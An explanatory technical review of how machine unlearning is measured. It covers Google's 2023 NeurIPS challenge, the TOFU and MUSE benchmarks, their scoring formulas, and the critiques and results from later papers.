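# How TOFU, MUSE and Google's 2023 challenge measure machine unlearning, and what their critics say

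## What counts as forgetting, and how did Google's 2023 challenge measure it?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. Usually, a person asks a company to delete their photographs after the company has trained a model on them. Deleting the files is easy, but changing the model is hard because training spreads the effect of each photograph over millions of numerical weights, and no one can reliably trace it. Three tests have strongly influenced how researchers judge whether unlearning has worked: a 2023 contest led by Google researchers and two 2024 tests for language models, TOFU and MUSE.

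The forget set is the items that the person wants removed. The retain set is the rest of the training data, whose effect the company wants to keep. Most tests also need a holdout set of similar data that was not used in training, for comparison.

One sure way to make a model forget is to discard it and train a new one on the retain set alone. This retrained model is the field's usual standard of comparison. Exact unlearning guarantees a match with the retrained model, and in practice it means retraining all of the model or the affected parts. Approximate unlearning uses less computation to change the existing model so that it resembles the retrained one, but without a guarantee. Its simplest form is gradient ascent, which adjusts the model's weights to raise its error on the forget set, whereas ordinary training adjusts them to lower error.

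Researchers often check unlearning with membership inference, a test that tries to tell from a model's output whether an item was in its training data. It works because models tend to be more confident about items they trained on. For text, researchers also use ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text reappears, in order, in the output. If seven words of a ten-word reference answer appear in the same order, ROUGE-L recall is 0.7. *SALAD* (2025), a study of language models for chip design, uses ROUGE-L to compare the model's answer with the true answer for each item in the forget set, and counts a lower score as better unlearning.

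A lower score is not always better, though. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) argues that an unlearned model's accuracy should match the retrained model's. A model that has never seen a particular face can still guess the person's age from what it learned from other faces.

### The contest and its definition of success

Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, describe the contest they organised for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It ran on the competition site Kaggle from September 11 to November 30, 2023, and 1,121 teams took part. The model was a small image network trained on CASIA-SURF, a collection of face images, to predict a person's age group. About 2% of the training images formed the forget set. The organisers kept all of each person's pictures either in or out of that set, as they would be in a real deletion request.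 Entrants submitted code without seeing the images, the models or the attacks used to evaluate their work.

The definition of success comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a published result can reveal about one person in the data. Training has a random element, so the same recipe gives a slightly different model each time. What matters is whether two whole distributions match: the models that unlearning produces and the models that retraining produces. A method achieves (ε,δ)-unlearning if, for any set of possible models, the chance of ending up in that set is nearly the same under both recipes. Neither chance may exceed the other by more than a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Write D for the training data, S for the forget set, A for training and U for unlearning. Then for every set R of models,

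Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. The definition fixes one training set and one forget set, so a good ε for one request promises nothing about the next.

Nobody can compute ε directly for a deep network, but an attacker's mistakes give an estimate. Suppose an attacker receives a model and has to label it "unlearned" or "retrained", and let R be the set of models that get the label "retrained". A retrained model falls in R unless the attacker misses it, so its chance is 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. An unlearned model falls in R only by mistake, at the false positive rate FPR. The inequality becomes 1 − FNR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, or

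ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR).

Swapping the two recipes gives a second lower bound on ε, and the organisers used the larger of the two. An attack can give only a lower bound, because a stronger attack might always give a higher one.

### From error rates to points

The organisers ran each entry 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models. For each forgotten image, they took the probability p that each model gave to the correct age group and rescaled it as ln(p/(1 − p)). This produced two groups of 512 numbers per image, and an attack was a rule for telling the groups apart. The simplest rule is a single cut-off, with "unlearned" on one side and "retrained" on the other. With some methods, one group forms a narrow peak inside the other's broader spread, which no single cut-off can separate, so the organisers added rules with two cut-offs that pick out the band between them.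 For each image, they tried many rules and kept the one that gave the largest ε.

Each image earns 2/2ⁿ points, where n is its ε divided by 0.5 and rounded down, so the points halve each time ε rises by 0.5. The forgetting score is the average over the forget set. The organisers multiplied this score by the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy to the retrained model's on the retain set, and by the same ratio on the test data. They also limited running time to roughly 20% of what retraining takes, which ruled out slow methods.

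These examples treat δ as practically zero. If the best attack on an image errs 40% of the time in each direction, ε is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which is less than one step, so the image earns full points. If the attack errs only 10% of the time in each direction, ε is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, which is four bins further down, so the image earns one sixteenth as much. (The paper's formula and its numbering of the bins differ by one, but this doesn't affect the ratio.) An entry can also lose points if the method damages the model, even when every image earns full points. If the model scores 90% on the retain set where the retrained model scores 99%, and 88% on test data against 96%, the two ratios multiply to 0.83 and the entry loses a sixth of its score.

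Because the forgetting score is an average, a high score doesn't guarantee that every image a person wanted deleted has been forgotten. If 95 images out of 100 earn full points and an attacker can identify the other five without error, the score is still 95% of the maximum. The organisers considered scoring by the worst image instead, but decided that this would be too pessimistic and would hide real differences between methods, because many looked alike at their worst.

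### What the organisers found

After the contest, Triantafillou and colleagues compared seven of the leading entries with five methods from the literature, using more models than was practical during the contest. Several entries beat all five methods on forgetting and on the final score. Most entries first damaged the model, by resetting some weights or adding noise, and then repaired it by training it further on the retain set. The entry with the best forgetting score pruned 99% of the weights before retraining what was left, and its score fell more than any other entry's when the organisers adjusted for accuracy.

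They also checked their score against the "accuracy gap", probably the most common measure in the field. This is the difference in forget-set accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model. Retrained models put 85.6% of the forgotten faces in the right age group. A baseline that only continued training on the retain set got 93.6%, a gap of eight points, and did badly on both measures. Among the other methods, some with similar gaps had very different forgetting scores. This can happen because two models can get the same share of faces right while treating individual faces quite differently. *Learning with Unlearning*, from November 2026, still uses the accuracy gap as its primary measure.

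As a shortcut, the contest started all 512 runs of each entry from the same trained model, whereas the fuller analysis used a fresh one for each run. The shortcut underrated the entry from the team Fanchuan, which won anyway. The organisers suspect that Fanchuan's method, which adds no noise of its own, could not cover the whole range of retrained models from a single starting point. Their other, less drastic shortcuts left the ranking stable.

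The organisers interpret the entries' win over older methods cautiously. Entrants had spent weeks improving this score, while the older methods were designed for other purposes. To make the comparison fairer, the organisers tuned the older methods on the same score. On a second dataset, of handwritten characters, some entries kept their lead after light tuning and others lost it. The organisers found no settings that worked well for Fanchuan's entry on that dataset.

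### Weak attackers and lucky starting points

Many papers have reported that, after unlearning, an attacker can do little better than guess. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, attribute much of this to weak attackers. The usual membership test applies one threshold to all items, so it misclassifies some of them. For example, a model may be very confident about an easy picture it never trained on and unsure about an odd picture it did train on. Their stronger test, U-LiRA, makes a separate rule for each item, based on models that trained on the item and then unlearned it and models that never trained on it.

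They trained 256 image classifiers and derived 10,240 unlearned models from them. Before unlearning, both the ordinary test and U-LiRA were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best methods, the ordinary test's accuracy fell below 55%, but U-LiRA's margin over guessing was two to three times as large, so the ordinary test made unlearning look more successful than it was. One method, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, also reduced the privacy of people who had not asked to be forgotten, making nearly 70% of the retained items easier to identify. On Google's language model PaLM 2, U-LiRA stayed above 80% accuracy for everything except random strings. Those were hardest to identify after two rounds of unlearning but fully exposed again by the tenth, probably because the model's error on them had become large enough to identify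 them. Both tests ranked the methods in much the same order, which is an argument for using tests that take less computation.

The contest avoids most of this criticism. Its attacks work image by image, and Hayes and Triantafillou co-wrote both papers. It also avoids a flaw in U-LiRA that *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) points out. If an unlearning method ruins the model, every item looks unlearned. The attacker then labels every item as forgotten, which is right for all the forgotten items and wrong for all the unseen ones. Its accuracy averages 50%, the same score that perfect unlearning would produce. The contest compares the unlearned and retrained models on the same image, so it would detect the damage.

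A harder problem is that the challenge's measure uses only the model's outputs. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, trained 502 models, leaving out one training item at a time so that they knew it was gone. Many of these true deletions left no detectable trace in the outputs, and for 7.8% of items in one test the trace appeared only in the network's internal activations. A method that did nothing could earn full points in the contest for such an item. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes privacy (whether an outsider can infer that the item was in the training data) from efficacy (whether it has actually gone). The organisers chose outputs partly for practical reasons, and they cite earlier work in which access to a model's internals did not always make an attack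 stronger.

*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) tested seven of the challenge's top entries and eleven other methods on five image datasets, with ten starting models each. The winner was less reliable than in the contest. The runner-up was in the best group for matching the retrained model's accuracy in eight of nine settings, and for resisting a simple membership test in all nine. The fifth-placed entry did almost as well, though the organisers had left it out of their own analysis because they could not reproduce it. Both also resisted U-LiRA. Plain gradient ascent never reached the best group on either measure. Even on retrained models, the simple test classed 10% of the forget images as forgotten in all ten runs, so its result, whether at chance or away from it, does not prove whether a method worked.

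The ten starting models matter because of a problem that Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, measured. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. Researchers commonly repeat the unlearning with several seeds but start every time from one trained model. With I trained models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

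(1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J),

where the two σ² terms are the variances due to training and to unlearning. More unlearning runs shrink only the second term. Lanyon and colleagues estimated both terms from 75 trained models with ten unlearning runs each. For one method, UNSIR, the average variances in forget-set accuracy were about 38.6 and 22.9 when the task was to forget a whole class of images. One trained model with ten unlearning runs then gives a standard error of 6.4 percentage points. Ten trained models with one run each give 2.5. A few methods went the other way, with more variation from unlearning than from training. In a small trial on TOFU with a language model, five starting models were enough to scatter some methods over nearly the full range of possible scores.

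The contest had I = 1 and J = 512. Lanyon and colleagues did not measure its ε, so their figures do not apply to it directly, but Fanchuan's entry was underrated, as one would expect from their argument. They criticise the organisers' experiments in general for using a single starting model. This criticism is fair of the contest but not of the later analysis, whose main setup drew fresh models every time.

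### The price of the standard

Evaluating a method with fresh models takes a lot of compute. Each unlearning run can use up to a fifth of the compute of retraining, so 512 runs for one entry can use as much as about 100 retrainings, and the comparison also needs 512 retrained models. The organisers' most careful setup repeats the comparison 20 times with 1,024 new models of each kind, which comes to 20,480 retrained models. Reusing models from a pool of 8,192 gave a decent approximation. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that an approximate method loses its purpose if checking it takes more compute than retraining. A company could check a method once and trust it for later requests, but only if its performance carries over to new data, and the contest winner's performance did not carry over well.

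Later work has mostly kept the idea and tried to reduce the computation it needs. *When unlearning is free* (2025) builds on the contest's official code. *Attribute-to-Delete* proposes a direct measure of distance from the retrained models that needs around 100 unlearning trials, compared with about 2,000 for U-LiRA. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) certifies lower bounds on ε by having an auditor recover a hidden pattern across batches of the forget set. With ten runs, a perfect guess over 100 batches would certify an ε of at least 67.87. The contest's method could not produce a finite value much above 6, because with 512 models the smallest nonzero error rate it could measure was 1 in 512. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) drops the retrained model and tests for statistical dependence between the unlearned model and the forgotten data.

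Retraining a large language model even once may be infeasible. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "unlearning", acknowledges this but argues that unlearning should still be defined by retraining. It says researchers who cannot retrain should name and justify their substitute, or make a weaker claim, such as that the model no longer discloses the material. TOFU uses models small enough to retrain once but not hundreds of times, so it compares each unlearned model with a single retrained one.

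## How does TOFU score forgetting, and what can its score miss?

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the test in *TOFU* from profiles of 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote each profile as 20 questions with answers. In a trial run, GPT-4 had put most of the births between 1970 and 1980 and filled the book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers", so for the final version the researchers specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations. They then gave two small, already trained language models a short extra round of training, called fine-tuning, on the 4,000 question-answer pairs. Llama-2-7B, the larger of the two, had a ROUGE score of 0.36 on this material before fine-tuning and 0.98 after. The forget set is everything about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data.

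Invented people give a clean test because the model can have learned about them only in fine-tuning. Nobody knows how many pages of the training text mention a real person, so it is hard to produce a model that was certainly never trained on text about them. For TOFU, the researchers take the model from before fine-tuning and fine-tune it again without the invented authors in the forget set, which takes far less computation than training a language model from scratch. Maini and colleagues still considered that making hundreds of copies, as in the Google challenge, would take too much computation for language models, so they take their statistics from the questions instead. They acknowledge that the design covers only what a model learned in fine-tuning.

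### The truth ratio

A model can put the same fact in many ways, so the probability of one exact sentence is a poor guide to what it knows. Fine-tuning also inflates the probability of the very sentences in the training data. TOFU therefore uses a paraphrase of the right answer and compares it with five wrong answers in the same form, all written by GPT-4. One question asks in which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mainly writes. The paraphrase names historical fiction, and a wrong answer names romance. For a question q with paraphrased right answer ã and wrong answers â₁ to â₅, the truth ratio is

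R = [ (1/5) · Σᵢ P(âᵢ | q)^(1/|âᵢ|) ] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|),

where |a| is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. The exponent makes long and short answers comparable. If a model gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of only about 0.001, and the tenth root brings it back to 0.5.

Suppose that a fine-tuned model gives the paraphrase a probability of 0.60 per token and the wrong answers 0.15 on average. Then R is 0.25, which reflects the much higher probability of the correct answer. A retrained model, which hasn't learned the answer, might give 0.30 and 0.27, so R would be 0.9.

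### Model utility

TOFU also measures how well the model still works after unlearning, because a method that ruins the model is useless however well it forgets. It uses three sets of questions, increasingly distant from the forget set, about the remaining fictitious authors, real authors, and general facts. On each set it computes three scores between 0 and 1: the probability of the right answer, the ROUGE-L recall of the model's own answer, and 1 − R (or zero if R is above 1). Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine scores, which is nine divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

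Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that one very low score would noticeably lower the overall score. If eight scores are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.05, the ordinary average is still 0.72, but the harmonic mean is 9/(8/0.8 + 1/0.05) = 9/30, or 0.30.

### Forget quality and the number of questions

The forgetting score compares two collections of truth ratios, one from the unlearned model and one from the retrained model, on the questions in the forget set. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test looks for the value of R at which the two collections differ most. If 70% of the unlearned model's ratios lie below 0.6 but only 50% of the retrained model's do, and the difference is nowhere larger, the gap D is 0.2. The test then gives a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if both collections came from the same distribution. TOFU calls this p-value forget quality. With n questions for each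 model, the formula that Maini and colleagues give comes to

p ≈ 2 · exp(−n · D²).

A high p counts as good forgetting, and the usual threshold is 0.05. But p depends on the number of questions as well as the gap. The table shows this for TOFU's three tasks. Its last column gives the scores Maini and colleagues report for a Llama-2-7B model that has unlearned nothing.

| Authors to forget | Questions | p for a gap of 0.2 | Gap at which p is 0.05 | p with no unlearning |
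|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

So the same gap passes comfortably with two authors and fails hopelessly with twenty. The last column is more surprising. If one solves the formula for D, the model that has unlearned nothing has a gap of about 0.45 on the smallest task and about 0.33 on the largest. It is, if anything, closer to the retrained model on the largest task, and yet its score there is fifteen orders of magnitude lower. (Some implementations score at most 300 questions, which softens the effect a little: a gap of 0.2 then gives a p of about 0.00001.)

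A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test failed to detect a difference, and with 40 questions it can easily miss a real one. The test also assumes two independent samples, but both models answer the same questions, which tends to raise the p-value. A forget quality of 0.99 doesn't mean that the model has forgotten 99% of the material. When Maini and colleagues compared retrained models with each other on forgotten material, they got values from 0.77 to 0.99, so differences within that range don't show which method forgets better.

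### How the scores rose

Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods in 2024. One was plain gradient ascent. Two others combined it with a way to protect the retain set, either ordinary training on that set or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The fourth trained the model to answer questions about the forgotten authors with one of a hundred versions of "I don't know". On the 1% task, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05, and doubling the training time did not help the smaller model, Phi-1.5. On the larger tasks, some runs reached high forget quality but ruined the model's utility. Some models produced gibberish after two passes over the forget set; one answered a question about an author's career with a few sensible words and then "running running running". In one typical run, answers about the remaining fictitious authors deteriorated most, answers about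 real authors less, and general knowledge hardly at all.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, traced the collapse to gradient ascent giving an answer the same weight whether or not the model has already unlearned it. Their method, NPO, multiplies each answer's gradient by the weight 2p^β/(p^β + p₀^β), where p is the answer's current probability, p₀ is its probability before unlearning and β is a setting. The weight starts at 1 and, when β is 1, falls to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as it was before unlearning. On the 1% task, three versions of NPO came close to perfect forget quality, and on the 5% task, only NPO methods scored above 0.05. On the 10% task, a version that also trained on the retain set was the only method to pass while keeping most of the model's utility.

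A few months later, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, reported scores of 0.99 on the 1% task, 0.73 on the 5% task and 0.48 on the 10% task, with model utility unchanged at 0.62. They trained a small assistant model to remember the forget set, then subtracted its next-token preferences from those of the fine-tuned model at each step of an answer, leaving the fine-tuned model's weights unchanged. This may be enough if outsiders can only send questions to the combined system, but anyone who obtains the weights can recover the fine-tuned model by leaving out the subtraction. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) also got its highest scores, 0.914 on the 5% task and 0.671 on the 10% task, with a method that corrects the model's output and leaves the model itself unchanged. TOFU's score doesn't distinguish such methods from those that change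 the model's weights.

Scores for the same method also vary widely between papers. On the 1% task with Llama-2-7B, NPO's score is close to perfect in Zhang and colleagues' paper but 0.66 in Ji and colleagues', who attribute the difference to random seeds. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.0013. The choice of stopping point may partly explain the variation. Zhang and colleagues and Ji and colleagues both report each method at the epoch (one pass over the training data) where its forget quality peaks. For plain gradient ascent, the peak can be brief. On the 1% task, it came at the sixth training step, and the score fell sharply afterwards. Finding the peak requires a retrained model, which a company doesn't have if it is using unlearning to avoid retraining.

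A November 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues shows that researchers still use both of TOFU's scores, and how loosely they read them. Its best p-values on the 1% task are 0.054 with Phi-1.5 and 0.027 with Llama-2-7B, so only the Phi-1.5 result passes, and narrowly. On the 5% task the best p-values are around 10⁻⁷. The paper presents this as an improvement, and it is one, since the model before unlearning scored about 10⁻¹³ or lower, but a statistical test would still easily distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained one. Their own method scores lower on the 5% task because the test uses more questions, though Wang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the task's greater difficulty. With Phi-1.5, a p-value of 0.054 on 40 questions corresponds to a gap of 0.30, and one of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ on 200 questions corresponds to a gap of 0.28, so the method did slightly better on the larger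 task.

Other recent papers keep TOFU's data but change the scoring. *TULIP* (2026) keeps forget quality but computes model utility as an average of ROUGE-L recalls, so its model utility is not comparable with TOFU's. This average also falls less than a harmonic mean would when one component collapses. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) measures forgetting by ROUGE-L recall on the forget questions. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) keeps model utility but replaces forget quality with a combination of four other measures, then combines its forgetting and retention scores as a root mean square. Unlike a harmonic mean, a root mean square favors uneven scores, so a model with 1 for forgetting and 0 for retention gets 0.71, slightly more than a model with 0.7 for both.

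### Gibberish

Maini and colleagues themselves point out that a model can earn a high forgetting score without proper unlearning. A model that outputs gibberish may give right and wrong answers similar, very low probabilities, so its truth ratios can resemble those of the retrained model. They argue that anyone who looks at both scores will notice, because such a model also has very low utility.

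Block and colleagues' results include a case where checking model utility alongside forget quality works as intended. RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activations on the forget set, got a forget quality of 0.532 on the 5% task, ten times the threshold, but its model utility was 0.000.

A broken model doesn't always score well, though. In Maini and colleagues' own checks, a model with random weights scored about as badly as one that had unlearned nothing. In the same checks, Llama-2-7B before any fine-tuning failed the test, scoring 0.03 on the 5% task and 0.003 on the 10% task, even though it had never been trained on the fictitious authors and had nothing to forget. The test probably detected a difference in style, because a retrained model has learned the style of thousands of answers about other invented authors.

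Model utility covers the remaining authors, real authors and general facts, but not the forget set, so a method that makes the model talk nonsense only when asked about a forgotten author loses no utility. Block and colleagues add that utility can rise even when the model's answers don't improve. One method they tested on the 10% task ended with a utility of 0.697, above the original model's 0.637, although its written answers got slightly worse. They prefer a version of utility based on ROUGE-L alone. That version favours their own method, which lowers the probabilities of right answers but mostly leaves the written answers intact.

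### A model that still recites

In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) challenged TOFU's use of paraphrased answers in its score. They applied gradient ascent to a Llama-3.1-8B model on the 1% task and reported forget quality as a base-10 logarithm, so that 0 is perfect. The score improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still recited answers from the forget set, including, word for word, that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When Cho and colleagues replaced the paraphrases with the original answers, the score fell to −31.05. An exact test on 40 questions per model cannot go below about −22.7, so the direction of this last figure matters more than its size. Gradient ascent had brought the probabilities of the paraphrases close to the retrained model's, but left the sentences it was supposed to remove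 highly probable.

This result shows that forget quality can improve greatly without any forgetting, which matters for papers that present a rise from one failing score to another as progress. The reciting model still fails the test. Its score of −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.00001, while the passing threshold of 0.05 is about −1.3 on this scale. In Maini and colleagues' experiments with an older model, even no unlearning scored higher on the same task, at −3.3.

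Cho and colleagues' stronger evidence concerns methods that do pass. They propose a measure called FADE, which drops fixed answers altogether. For each question it draws 100 answers from the retrained model and 100 from the unlearned model, and asks how probable each answer is under both:

FADE = E over retrained answers [ln(p_retrained / p_unlearned)] + E over unlearned answers [ln(p_unlearned / p_retrained)].

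The distance between identical models is zero. But retrained models differ by chance, so Cho and colleagues trained three with different seeds and used the distance between them as the realistic target.

One of their examples asks for the profession of an invented author's father. A retrained model's guesses are a videographer, a dermatologist in Taipei and a massage therapist. Its guess of "a professional videographer" has a negative log probability of 1.2. The same sentence scores 2.8 and 6.4 under two other retrained models, so it is a fairly natural answer for them too. It scores 14.4 under a model trained to prefer refusals, so this answer contributes a difference of 13.2 to the first average. Under gradient ascent the figure is 1,856.

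None of the five methods they tested came near the target on any of the three tasks. Gradient ascent, with or without training on the retain set, moved further from the retrained model as unlearning went on. Inverted hinge loss (IHL) looked nearly optimal on both forget quality and model utility on the 10% task, but a model unlearned with it answered a question about the father's profession with "the the the the". Model utility cannot detect nonsense that is confined to forgotten authors, and the high forget quality did not reveal it either.

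FADE measures how far a model is from the retrained one, counting harmless differences too, so a bad value does not mean that the information is still there. A model that answers "the the the" may have lost the information entirely, and a polite refusal may be all that the person who asked for deletion wanted. FADE is therefore better evidence that these methods fail to imitate retraining than that they hide knowledge. But if a model breaks down only when asked about certain names, an outsider might infer whom it was supposed to forget.

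Like forget quality, FADE needs a retrained model to set its target, and preferably several, so neither measure can be used where retraining is infeasible. *Forget What Comes Next* avoids this requirement in one experiment by unlearning random noise that other researchers had planted in a model's training data. Theory predicts how a model that never saw the noise would score, so no retrained model is needed, but the method works only for data that someone planted in advance.

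## How does MUSE score forgetting, and how far can its privacy measure be trusted?

TOFU tests models with short questions about invented people. In practice, a request may come from a newspaper or a novelist with long texts, who may object that the model recites a page, that it answers questions about the page, or that an outsider can tell it was trained on the page. *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) scores these failures separately, as three of its six criteria. A data owner wants a model with no verbatim memorization, no knowledge memorization and no privacy leakage. A deployer, the company that runs the model, wants it to stay useful on everything else and wants an unlearning method that can handle large requests and repeated ones.

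MUSE uses two bodies of text. The news corpus consists of BBC articles collected after August 2023, which Shi and colleagues randomly divided into forget, retain and holdout sets. In the books corpus, the forget set is text from the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is articles from a fan wiki about them, so a method has to remove the novels while keeping closely related facts. Like TOFU, MUSE adds the material by fine-tuning models that had not seen it before. It trains Llama-2-7B on the news and ICLM-7B on the books, for five epochs each. This again makes it practical to retrain a model without the forget set.

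### Two memory scores and a privacy score

To measure verbatim memorization, the tester gives the model the first l tokens of a passage x from the forget set and compares what it writes next with the real continuation. To measure knowledge memorization, the tester asks questions q that GPT-4 wrote about the passages, with answers a copied word for word from the text. If f(·) is the model's output,

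VerbMem = average over passages of ROUGE-L( f(x₁ … x_l), x_{l+1} … )

KnowMem = average over questions of ROUGE-L( f(q), a ).

ROUGE-L here is the harmonic mean of the share of the reference that reappears in the output and the share of the output that matches the reference. One question asks who will moderate an online event with the politician Ron DeSantis, and the reference answer is "tech entrepreneur David Sacks". A model that answers "David Sacks" gets 0.67, because it reproduces half of the reference and adds nothing. A model that wrongly answers "tech entrepreneur Elon Musk" gets 0.5, so a model without this information can score well above zero.

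The privacy score uses a membership inference method called Min-K% Prob, which Shi had earlier developed with other colleagues. It takes the K% of tokens in a text that the model found least likely and averages their log probabilities:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|I|) · Σ_{i∈I} ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where I is the set of those positions. Any competent model can predict the common words in a text, so the unlikely ones are better evidence of whether it has trained on that text. Shi and colleagues set K to 40 by default in their code, so in a ten-token sentence the method uses four tokens. If a model gives these four probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the score is −2.7. A model that trained on the sentence might give 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, for a score of −0.6.

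The next step compares two sets of texts through a number called the AUC (area under the curve). In MUSE, it is the chance that a randomly chosen forget text looks less familiar to the model, by Min-K% Prob, than a randomly chosen holdout text. For a model that trained on neither set it should be about 0.5, and for one that remembers the forget set it is near 0. (Most papers count in the other direction, so that 1 means remembered. The MUSE preprint describes it that way too, but its code and results have the direction given here.) Privacy leakage is the relative difference from the retrained model, in percent:

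PrivLeak = 100 · (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained.

On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC is 0.47. The original model, before any unlearning, has a PrivLeak of −99.8, which means an AUC of 0.47 × 0.002, or about 0.001. Practically every forget article scores as more familiar than any holdout article. Shi and colleagues call a strongly negative result under-unlearning. One version of NPO has a PrivLeak of 105.8, which means an AUC of 0.47 × 2.058, or about 0.97. This is over-unlearning, where the forget articles score as less familiar than nearly all the holdout articles, which the model was never trained on. In either case, an outsider can compare an article with similar ones, see that the model's response to it is abnormal, and infer that it was once in the training set.

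### Results on the news articles

Shi and colleagues tested eight methods. Six were versions of gradient ascent and NPO, each run alone and with each of the two protections from the TOFU experiments (training on the retain set, or the penalty for departing from the original model). The "task vector" method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then subtracts that change from the original weights. "Who's Harry Potter" does a similar subtraction on the next-token probabilities instead of the weights. The table gives the scores from the July 2024 preprint. The AUCs were calculated from PrivLeak and the retrained model's AUC of 0.47.

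| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge | PrivLeak | AUC | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 0.00 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 0.47 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.49 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 0.98 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 0.02 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.58 | 0.0 |
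| NPO, retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 0.97 | 40.5 |
| NPO, penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 0.02 | 45.4 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 0.00 | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 0.99 | 28.3 |

The retrained model scores 20.8 and 33.1 on the two memory measures even though it has never seen the forget articles, so successful unlearning should not produce a score of zero. Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO reach zero because they ruin the model. One epoch of either method also reduces utility (the KnowMem score on the retain set) to zero.

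Gradient ascent also has the best PrivLeak in the table. MUSE's passing range is −5 to 5, which corresponds to AUCs between about 0.447 and 0.494, and gradient ascent's AUC falls outside it by about 0.001. The ruined model probably assigns similarly low probabilities to forgotten and unseen articles, so an attacker can't separate them. Like TOFU's forget quality, PrivLeak means little unless the reader also checks utility.

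NPO with retain training shows why MUSE needs two memory scores. The model hardly recites anything after unlearning, but it answers questions about the forgotten articles almost as well as before. The confidence intervals of its knowledge scores before and after unlearning overlap.

The preprint contains some slips. It gives the books' forget set as 3.3 million tokens in one place and 1.1 million in others. The larger figure is also the size of the enlarged news set, so 1.1 million is probably right. The text gives the loss of utility as 24.2% to 100%, but the detailed results include losses of 17.4% and 18.5% on the news, where the task vector method neither loses utility nor forgets anything. Shi and colleagues repeat in the abstract of the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 that only one of the eight methods avoids severe privacy leakage. This is apparently gradient ascent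 on the news, since no method scores closer to zero than −24.3 on the books.

To test the deployer's other two criteria, Shi and colleagues enlarged the news forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and separately made four unlearning requests in a row, each of 0.8 million tokens. With gradient ascent, NPO and their variants, utility fell as the forget set grew and tended to fall with each further request. Repeated requests matter because European law gives a company limited time to respond, so it can't always wait and process several deletions together.

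### Rounding the weights

Deployers often save memory by storing a model's weights at lower precision, which is called quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024; a different Zhang from the one who led the work on NPO) tested what this does to unlearned models in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They ran the same six versions of gradient ascent and NPO on both MUSE corpora, then rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits. The table shows news scores at full precision and then at 4 bits.

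| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge | PrivLeak | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | −99.8 → −99.8 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 0.0 → −2.2 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 87.1 → −99.1 | 34.2 → 47.7 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 107.2 → −99.8 | 38.6 → 48.2 |

After rounding to 4 bits, the NPO model is almost the same as the original model rounded the same way. Its PrivLeak has gone from strong over-unlearning to no unlearning at all, without any new training. Rounding to 8 bits changed little, and two more sophisticated 4-bit methods gave much the same results as simple rounding.

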